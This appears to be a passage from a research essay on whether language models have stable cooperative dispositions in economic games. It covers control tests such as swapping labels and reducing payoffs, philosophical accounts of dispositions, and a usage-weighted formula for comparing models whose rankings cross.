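A tendency to pick option A regardless of its effect on others is a disposition, but not a cooperative one. A stable order among models is therefore stronger evidence that they differ in some lasting way than that they differ in cooperativeness. To establish that models differ in cooperativeness, researchers have to show that a model's choices depend on how an action affects others, not on the action's letter, name or size.

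Along with swapping the labels, the test needs a version that keeps them but changes the payoffs so that the action no longer helps anyone. In a public goods game, researchers could multiply the pot by 0.5 instead of 1.6, so that every token given loses half its value. A model disposed to benefit the group should then stop giving, while one biased toward high numbers or the word "contribute" would continue.

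Passing both halves still wouldn't show why a model cooperates, but researchers can use the word "disposition" without knowing the reason. The word is useful when it helps them predict the order of the models in framings and games they haven't yet tried, rather than only renaming the results already collected.

### What "more cooperative" means when orders cross

One could also object that the standard is too strong. Suppose one model cooperates 80% of the time with friends and 20% with rival firms, while another cooperates half the time with both. Their ranking reverses, so they fail the test of rank-order stability. But the first model may be acting sensibly, because friends are more likely to return a favour, and the standard seems to penalise it for using that cue.

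The crossover rules out the claim that one of the two models is more cooperative under every framing. The first model may still have a disposition, because its cooperation may follow a reliable if-then profile, changing with the framing in a consistent way.

As the philosopher Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions starts from the point that fragility comes in degrees, while a statement such as "it would break if dropped" is simply true or false. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one corner with exactly the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile, even though it would break in that one case, and a crystal glass that survives one odd kind of fall is still fragile.

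Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that an object is disposed to behave in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. One object is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of them. On this account, one model is more cooperative than another if it would cooperate in a greater proportion of the relevant situations, even if their order reverses in a few of them.

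Vetter objects that Manley and Wasserman never say what makes a proportion of cases "suitable". It may be 70% for a dropped glass, but in their own example, a man counts as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on only about a third of evenings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to call a model cooperative without comparing it to anything, but it matters less for comparisons because they need no threshold.

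Comparisons have a different difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises. There are infinitely many possible cases, and it is unclear how to count them or how much weight each should get. For language models, the weights can come from the intended use. If w(f) is the share of uses that resemble framing f, model a's overall lead over model b is

lead = Σ w(f) × [y(a,f) − y(b,f)]

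where y is the cooperation rate. If a leads in every framing, each term is positive or zero, so a comes out ahead whatever the weights are. This is the main practical value of a stable order, since two people who disagree about which situations matter most can still agree on which model is more cooperative. Once the order crosses, some choice of weights will favour either model. The model that cooperates 80% of the time with friends and 20% with rivals is more cooperative than the one that always cooperates half the time only if friends make up more than half of its partners.

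Even when two models swap places as the framing changes, one can still be the more cooperative choice across a fairly wide range of uses. In the interrogation game, Grok 4.20 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 36 points at the original penalties and trailed it by 14 at the smallest ones. If each of a buyer's uses resembled one of those two cases, Grok would be the more cooperative choice overall unless more than 72% of the uses resembled the smallest-penalty case (calculated here).

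Averaging across the two instructions can also hide large differences between models. By this measure, Claude and Qwen3 were equally disposed to cooperate at the larger stakes, although each cooperated far more than the other under one of the instructions. A buyer who already knows which instruction the agent will receive should compare the models under that instruction.
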